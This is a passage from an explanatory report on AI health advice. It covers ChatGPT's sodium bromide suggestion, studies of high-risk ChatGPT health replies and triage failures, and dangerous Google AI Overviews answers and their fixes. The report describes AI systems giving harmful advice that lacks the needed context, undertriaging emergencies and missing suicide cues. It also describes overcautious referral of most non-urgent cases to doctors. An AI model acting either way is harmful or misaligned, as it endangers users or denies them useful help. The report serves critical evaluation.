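Several news reports went further. FOX 10 Phoenix named the chatbot as the cause in its headline, *ChatGPT dietary advice sends man to hospital with dangerous chemical poisoning*, as did Al-Sibai, though nobody outside the conversation knows whether the advice was dietary. The Jerusalem Post wrote that ChatGPT had suggested the swap to the man without a specific health warning, but that detail comes from the physicians' experiment. The Guardian's *Man develops rare condition after ChatGPT query over stopping eating salt* (2025) and 404 Media's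 *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* reported only that the illness came after he consulted ChatGPT.

OpenAI did not dispute the patient's account. It replied that under its terms ChatGPT is "not intended for use in the treatment of any health condition", and that it had trained its systems to encourage people to seek professional guidance. The terms may matter in court, but they do little to protect a user who thinks he is asking about chemistry or diet and does not consider himself ill.

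### Have later models become better at missing context?

The bromide answer is a clear example of missing context, where a reply that is acceptable for some purposes or people is dangerous for the person who asked. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses. Tessa made the same kind of error when it recommended a calorie deficit. A model can avoid such errors by using what the user has already revealed or by asking for more context.

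A study of real conversations found little sign of improvement up to early 2026. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, released by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella in October 2026, examined 15,555 health conversations from ChatGPT histories donated by users in four countries. A Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), and each conversation received the score of its worst reply. Roughly one in five conversations scored 3 or below, which the study counts as high-risk. The share was 8–12% for general health information but 33–48% for questions about symptoms or existing conditions. In one high-risk case, ChatGPT recommended diet and exercise to a user with severe anaemia who needed urgent care.

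The researchers then gave the judge a profile of the user, compiled from that person's earlier conversations, and had it score the same replies again. They could do this for 5,657 conversations. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the country, and about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe no longer did. Scores for fitness advice changed most. A plan of heavy exercises scored 6 without the profile and 1 with it, as the profile included a history of surgery on the small intestine.

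Part of that rise may come from the method. The second set of instructions told the judge to look for vulnerabilities and allowed it to take off a point for users who had several. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella answer that the separate ratings for likelihood of harm, severity and safeguards all moved in the same direction, but those instructions might have shifted all three ratings. Scoring the replies against some other user's profile would have been a better check. ChatGPT may also have had no access to the earlier conversations when it answered, so not every such reply was necessarily a failure to use information it had.

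The trend across versions is the study's most surprising result:

| Country | High-risk, GPT-3.5 | High-risk, GPT-5.1 | High-risk, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

The figures for GPT-5.2 rest on only 30 to 282 conversations per country, and the fall is clear only in India and Nigeria, according to the study. The earlier rise does not prove that the models became more dangerous, because people may have asked harder questions as they came to trust ChatGPT. Longer conversations also offer more chances of a bad reply, and one bad reply is enough to make a conversation high-risk. However, among 240 people who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions, the share of high-risk conversations rose from 19.0% to 27.8%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella claim only that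 risk did not decline as ChatGPT was upgraded, and their data support this.

The ratings also measure risk, not injury, and an AI judge assigned them. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in each, but no clinician checked the scores. The donors were a convenience sample, so the rates do not describe whole countries. The conversations end in February 2026, before OpenAI released its later models.

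### The 52% figure

A more famous figure is 52%, the share of test emergencies for which ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. OpenAI launched this version of ChatGPT for medical questions in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) summarises the study, which appeared in Nature Medicine in February. Physicians wrote 60 cases and varied each in 16 ways, for instance by adding someone who played down the symptoms, for a total of 960 interactions. ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well, but in one asthma case it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. Its suicide-risk alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when a user described a specific plan.

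Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 52% is 33 answers out of 64, and that all 64 come from just four cases. Two describe asthma attacks and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid caused by a lack of insulin. The chatbot also had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suspected that this format produced many of the errors, and their results at first seemed to support this. On an asthma case of their own, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 trials when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely.

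Then they ran the original cases through six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and got the opposite result. The models undertriaged the four emergencies in 17% of responses in the original format and in 50% of free-text responses to patient-style messages. All the undertriaged free-text responses recommended same-day care, which the graders had to count as "within 24–48 hours" because the only more urgent grade was "emergency department now". Whether recommending same-day care is a serious mistake depends on the patient, since a few hours can matter in both conditions.

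So 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. The reply by Fraile Navarro and colleagues does not show that the product is safe either, because they did not test it. Their most useful finding is that 60% of free-text answers depended on something the chatbot had asked the patient to check or report. Neither study let the patient respond, so neither measured how well a chatbot gets missing context by asking for it.

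*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (April 2026) has the same limit because each message already contained everything needed to judge its urgency. The chatbots rated 23 emergencies as less urgent than they were and reported high confidence each time, so a user could not have identified the bad answers by how sure they sounded. OpenAI has since said, in response to a lawsuit covered in EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, that its newer models are better at recognising when someone needs professional care. That may well be true, but none of these studies tested the models that people were using by late 2026.

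### When caution does harm

Making chatbots more cautious in every case would not solve the problem. In the same test, ChatGPT Health sent about 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). Unnecessary visits cost money and can lead to tests and treatment that carry their own risks.

Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that excessive caution is especially bad for people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Telling such a person to monitor a harmless symptom can reinforce the habit of checking that keeps the illness going. The argument is plausible, but their evidence is slight. They put 21 questions to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen, and one of the authors who wrote the questions also labelled the answers. They did not measure how the answers affected anyone's anxiety.

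The objection hardly applies to bromide, because a plain warning not to eat it would not have inconvenienced a chemist. It does count against attaching a general disclaimer to every answer. When the physicians tested ChatGPT, it gave something close to such a disclaimer by saying that context matters, which would have been little help to the patient.

Both sides want models to take more account of who is asking, but they disagree about how. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella would have ChatGPT check its advice against the user's history. Guo and colleagues object to giving AI companies a record of people's mental health, and want models to rely on the question itself. Using the user's history would catch risks that a question does not reveal, such as those from past surgery, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge that it would reduce privacy. They suggest profiles that stay on the user's device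 or expire. The bromide patient's medical history would have added little, since sodium bromide is no substitute for salt in anybody's diet. The only missing information was what the replacement was for, which ChatGPT could have asked.

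## Why did Google's AI Overviews give dangerous health answers, and were they fixed?

Google's summaries gave dangerous health answers mainly because they relied on bad sources, such as jokes, or left out information that a particular patient needed. Google removed the most notorious answers of 2024 within days, and its summaries have since become more accurate on general questions. But tests in 2026 still turned up health answers that could injure someone.

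Google released AI Overviews to the American public on 14 May 2024. After two weeks of bad publicity, it published an explanation by Liz Reid, its head of search. AI Overviews use a language model to summarise pages that the search engine has found, and Reid wrote that Google had built the feature "to only show information that is backed up by top web results". She argued that AI Overviews therefore generally do not "hallucinate", or make things up, as other language-model products might. She said that errors usually occurred because the system had misread the query or a web page, or because there was little good information to find.

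This is a fair description of the most famous errors, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because a summary can match its source and still be false.

### Rocks and glue

When someone asked how many rocks to eat, Google's summary cited geologists at UC Berkeley as recommending "at least one small rock per day" for the vitamins and minerals (Gruber, 2024). The advice came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. ResFrac, a company that makes geological software, had reposted part of the article. ResFrac says it did so because the photograph showed one of its advisers (*Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day*, 2021).

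Anyone who opened that page would probably see that it was a joke, because it suggests hiding loose rocks in ice cream and ends with Americans rushed to hospital after trying to eat boulders. The summary left out those details but kept the claim that geologists recommend eating a rock a day. It also included a serious warning, absent from ResFrac's excerpt, that pebbles can get stuck in the large intestine, which made the answer look balanced.

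Reid blamed a "data void", a subject on which the web has little good material. Hardly anyone writes seriously about how many rocks to eat, so a joke can be the most relevant page available. AI Overviews restated the joke as fact, whereas an ordinary search engine would have shown a link to it, and readers could have judged the page for themselves.

The other famous answer was about cheese sliding off pizza. Google's summary suggested adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to the sauce. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the tip to a joke in an 11-year-old comment on Reddit, a discussion site whose content Google pays to use.

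A data void cannot explain the bad answer about how to get cheese to stick to pizza. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* points out that this is a straightforward question, which Google had handled well before it added AI. Good answers existed, but the system used a bad one. Reid acknowledged that some summaries had drawn on "sarcastic or troll-y content" from forums. For health, this kind of error is more worrying than a data void, because most medical questions have plenty of both good and bad pages written about them.

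### Genuine errors and faked screenshots

Some of the worst answers shared online were fake. Reid wrote that summaries about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression "never appeared". The depression screenshot seemed to show Google repeating a Reddit user's suggestion to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. A New York Times report archived in the AI Incident Database described the image as manipulated, and a Google spokeswoman told the newspaper that Google's systems had never returned that result.

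Other outlets treated the bridge answer as real. The New Daily (2024) listed it among advice that users had received, and so did Quartz, even though its article quoted Reid's denial. Writers who still cite the answer as an example of dangerous AI advice are relying on a doctored picture.

Reid encouraged people who saw such screenshots to run the search themselves. That is a poor test, because the same query can produce different summaries and Google was removing bad ones at the time. Platformer's reporter got the rock answer from Google himself and later found it was gone. Someone who searched only after that might have concluded that the rock screenshots were fake too.

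Reporters who ran their own searches and showed the results to an expert produced better evidence. For *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral* (2024), AP asked Google which wild mushrooms to eat. Mary Catherine Aime, a mycologist at Purdue University, judged the summary mostly correct but said that the missing information could be "sickening or even fatal". To identify puffballs, the summary emphasised looking for solid white flesh, which many potentially deadly lookalikes also have. AP repeated the search on 31 May, after Google had announced its fixes. AP reported that Aime found the new answer different but "still problematic". It wrongly compared chanterelles to seashells or flowers.

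The mushroom answers got far less attention than the advice to eat rocks, but they were more dangerous because someone picking wild mushrooms might well follow a plausible tip about white flesh, while few people would eat a rock because a search engine recommended it.

None of these accounts identifies anyone injured by the 2024 answers. The journalist Katie Notopoulos ate a pizza made with glue, but she did so deliberately, for an article. An injury could easily have gone unrecorded, as DeVerna and colleagues argue about AI health advice in general.

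The bad publicity may have protected some readers. In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, an interview study, about a third of the participants commented on the summaries, and most of those who had read them were sceptical. One scrolled past because "this was the Google AI" that recommended eating rocks. Nobody reported ending a search at the summary, though people may search more carefully in front of a researcher. In a July 2025 survey cited in EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries*, 55% of respondents rated AI Overviews on health somewhat reliable and another 8% rated them very reliable.

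### The fixes and the "one in 7 million" figure

Reid announced more than a dozen technical changes. Google improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited satire and forum posts as sources, and stopped showing summaries for some kinds of query where they had not helped. It also tightened the rules on when a health question triggers a summary, but did not explain how. Fortune (2024) reported that Google was quietly showing fewer AI Overviews overall.

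That retreat did not last, at least for health. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis of 146 million results pages in which 44.1% of medical queries triggered an AI summary, more than double the overall rate. EMARKETER puts the rate at 89% for healthcare keywords in December 2025. The figures probably differ because they cover different sets of queries, but neither suggests that Google was avoiding health topics.

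Reid also said Google had found a breach of its content policies in fewer than one in 7 million of the different queries that triggered an AI Overview. This figure is much narrower than an error rate because it counts only the policy breaches Google found.

The numerator counts only violations, which Reid defined as content that is "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative". A false statement can qualify. According to AP, a summary that called Barack Obama a Muslim broke Google's policies, so the company removed it. But many errors break no policy, and Reid did not say whether the count included the answers about rocks and glue. The numerator also leaves out any violation that Google did not find, and a subtly wrong answer about chemotherapy is less likely to attract a complaint than an obscene one.

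The denominator is the number of different queries, not the number of times people saw the answers. If AI Overviews appeared on a billion different queries, Google's rate would allow for up to about 143 with a known violation. People would see bad summaries 143,000 times if they searched each of those 143 queries 1,000 times. The rate per search could also be lower than the rate per query if the violations were mostly on questions that almost nobody asks.

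Google's main defence in 2024 was that such errors were uncommon, and a spokesperson called the bad examples "extremely rare queries". Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews under fire for giving dangerous and wrong answers* noted in response that Google had said days earlier that 15% of queries are new. Individually rare queries together make up a large share of searches. Many health questions are rare in this sense because patients add their own symptoms, drugs and diagnoses.

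### What the Guardian found in 2026

On 2 January 2026, The Guardian (2026) published an investigation for which it ran health searches and showed the AI Overviews to charities and medical experts. Three examples received most of the coverage.

The first was advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods. Specialists recommend the opposite, because these patients struggle to keep their weight up. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called the advice "completely incorrect". She told the newspaper that someone who followed it might not take in enough calories, and might then be unable to tolerate chemotherapy or potentially life-saving surgery. EMARKETER described the advice as "guidance that isn't wrong but lacks crucial context", which is too generous. Eating less fat is reasonable advice for many people, but this summary was about people with pancreatic cancer, so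 it already had the crucial context.

The liver-test answers are a better example of missing context. People who asked for the normal range got numbers that took no account of age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, even though a result that is normal for one patient may be a warning sign in another. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* quotes Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, who raised two further problems. She said that a liver function test consists of several blood tests, so readers could compare their results with the wrong numbers, and that the summaries didn't mention that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. Even the right range for a patient could therefore have persuaded someone who was sick to skip a follow-up appointment.

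In the third case, Google's summary listed a Pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, among the tests for vaginal cancer. A woman with symptoms might wrongly take a recent clear result as a sign that she did not have vaginal cancer.

The Guardian chose its examples, so they cannot show how often such errors occur. The coverage did not identify an injured patient, although the OECD classified the harm in its monitor as having occurred. The errors concerned common illnesses and tests that good pages cover, so Google could not blame them on rare queries or a lack of good sources.

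Google objected to incomplete screenshots and said the summaries linked to reputable sources. It later added that its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances" the information was not inaccurate, which leaves open the possibility that it was inaccurate in others. A summary can also mislead when its source is reputable, since a hospital's reference range can be correct for its own laboratory but misleading for a patient whose blood was tested at another.

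By 11 January, Google had removed the summaries for two queries, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed the removal. But The Independent reported that slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range", still produced a summary. In 2024 Reid had written that Google does not "simply 'fix' queries one by one", but it seems to have done so for the liver tests, at least at first.

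In February, the Guardian followed up with a report on disclaimers, which the Irish Examiner also published as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. Readers saw no warning when a medical summary first appeared. They had to click "Show more" and go to the end of the longer text, where a notice in smaller, lighter type advised them to consult a professional. Google did not dispute the placement but said the summaries themselves frequently mention seeking medical attention "when appropriate".

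A more prominent notice might have led a cancer patient to check the dietary advice with a nurse. It would have been less help to someone whose liver test results appeared normal, because that person would have seen no reason to ask.

### What audits have measured

Reporters look for bad answers, while auditors choose a set of questions and examine whatever answers they get. The most detailed audit of health summaries is *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025). In April 2025, the researchers asked Google 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care, based on real Bing searches. An AI Overview appeared for 84% of them.

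On 322 results pages, Google showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet, a passage taken from a web page and displayed as a direct answer. The two answers were inconsistent in about a third of these cases. Only 1.8% of all pairs flatly contradicted each other, for example when one answer said something was safe and the other said it was unsafe. Another 18.7% gave numbers that did not match, and 11.8% differed in other ways, such as how serious they made a risk seem. One contradiction concerned eating feta cheese during pregnancy. Feta can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage.

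Hu and colleagues did not check the answers against medical guidelines, so consistent answers could both be wrong, and readers can't tell which of two inconsistent answers to believe. The result still undermines Google's assurance that AI Overviews are about as accurate as featured snippets, a defence made by Reid in 2024 and by the company in its reply to the Guardian. If the two often disagree, matching the accuracy of snippets is a low standard.

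Only 11% of the summaries advised consulting a health professional, which fits poorly with Google's claim that AI Overviews frequently do so. But many questions about babies don't require a doctor, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established which answers should include that advice.

Some of their findings favour Google. Among the most frequently used websites, 17% of those behind AI Overviews were low-credibility sites such as shops and social media, compared with 35% of those behind the ordinary links. Asking whether something was "safe" or "unsafe" made no statistically significant difference to the tone of the answer. Google's filters were also evidently catching some of the worst answers. The code of the results pages contained 157 summaries that Google had generated but hidden from users. These were less relevant than the visible ones and conflicted with the snippet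 more often, and many contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion material.

For The New York Times, the start-up Oumi later checked 4,326 Google searches using a standard set of general factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the summaries were correct 85% of the time with the model Gemini 2 in October and 91% with its successor, Gemini 3, in February. Google said that the study had "serious holes", and TechSpot notes that Oumi graded the answers with AI tools, which may make mistakes of their own.

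TechSpot also repeats an estimate of 57 million inaccurate answers an hour. This appears to be a tenth of Google's hourly searches, based on roughly 5 trillion searches a year. The calculation assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and that people's questions are as hard as the test's, so it is no more useful as an error rate than Google's figure of one in 7 million.

A less noticed result from Oumi matters more for health. Among the *correct* answers from Gemini 3, 56% could not be verified from the linked pages, up from 37% with Gemini 2, so the summaries had become harder to check even as they became more accurate. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) treats whether the cited sources support a claim, which it calls claim fidelity, separately from the quality of those sources. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, November 2026) reported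 an analysis in which one claim in nine lacked support in the cited sources. An unsupported claim may still be true, but these results are hard to reconcile with Reid's statement that the feature shows only what top web results back up.

The most worrying recent health results come from tests on accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. For Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), researchers wrote prompts about mental health between May and July and identified 214 that clearly called for a hotline or medical referral. AI Overviews provided one for 58% of these prompts, and AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google's search page, did so for 77%. Three years after Tessa's failure, AI Overviews also sometimes validated disordered eating, including purging.

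In some of the failures, AI Overviews missed a hint in the question. In one prompt, the user wrote that they would not need their Gmail account after they were "gone" and asked how to give their mother access. The summary correctly explained how to set up a legacy contact, but missed that the user might be planning suicide. Google already had a product that handled suicidal thoughts much better, as AI Mode gave a referral in 96% of such cases. Google said it had made changes to address some of the prompts, but Common Sense Media had not verified those changes before publication.

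### Two German rulings

Courts have begun to consider who is responsible for a false summary. In September 2025 the Frankfurt Regional Court refused an injunction sought by plastic surgeons over a summary of penis-lengthening surgery. The summary wrongly stated that surgeons sever the part of the penis inside the body. They cut only the ligaments that hold it in place. PPC Land quotes the court's conclusion that the statement was "ultimately not false" in context, because bullet points further down described the operation correctly. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports instead that the court accepted there was an error but found that the context had "healed" it.

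The judges assumed that people read as far as the bullet points, but many may not. When Hu and colleagues compared only the highlighted parts of the two answers, to imitate someone who skims, the share of inconsistent pairs rose from 32% to 41%. Still, the Frankfurt court accepted that a false summary could break German competition law and held that health information must meet particularly strict requirements for accuracy and clarity.

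On 28 May 2026, a Munich court went further and held Google directly liable for a summary that falsely linked a publishing house to subscription scams (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*). Google argued that users could check the linked sources, but the court found that the chance to disprove a statement does not excuse whoever published it (The Next Web, *A German court says Google’s AI Overviews are Google’s own words*). The ruling was a preliminary injunction, and Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that Google would appeal.

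If other courts adopt that reasoning, Google could not defend a false summary about cancer by pointing to its links. But the plaintiffs in both cases were businesses protecting their trade or reputation. A patient seeking compensation would also have to prove that the summary caused the injury.
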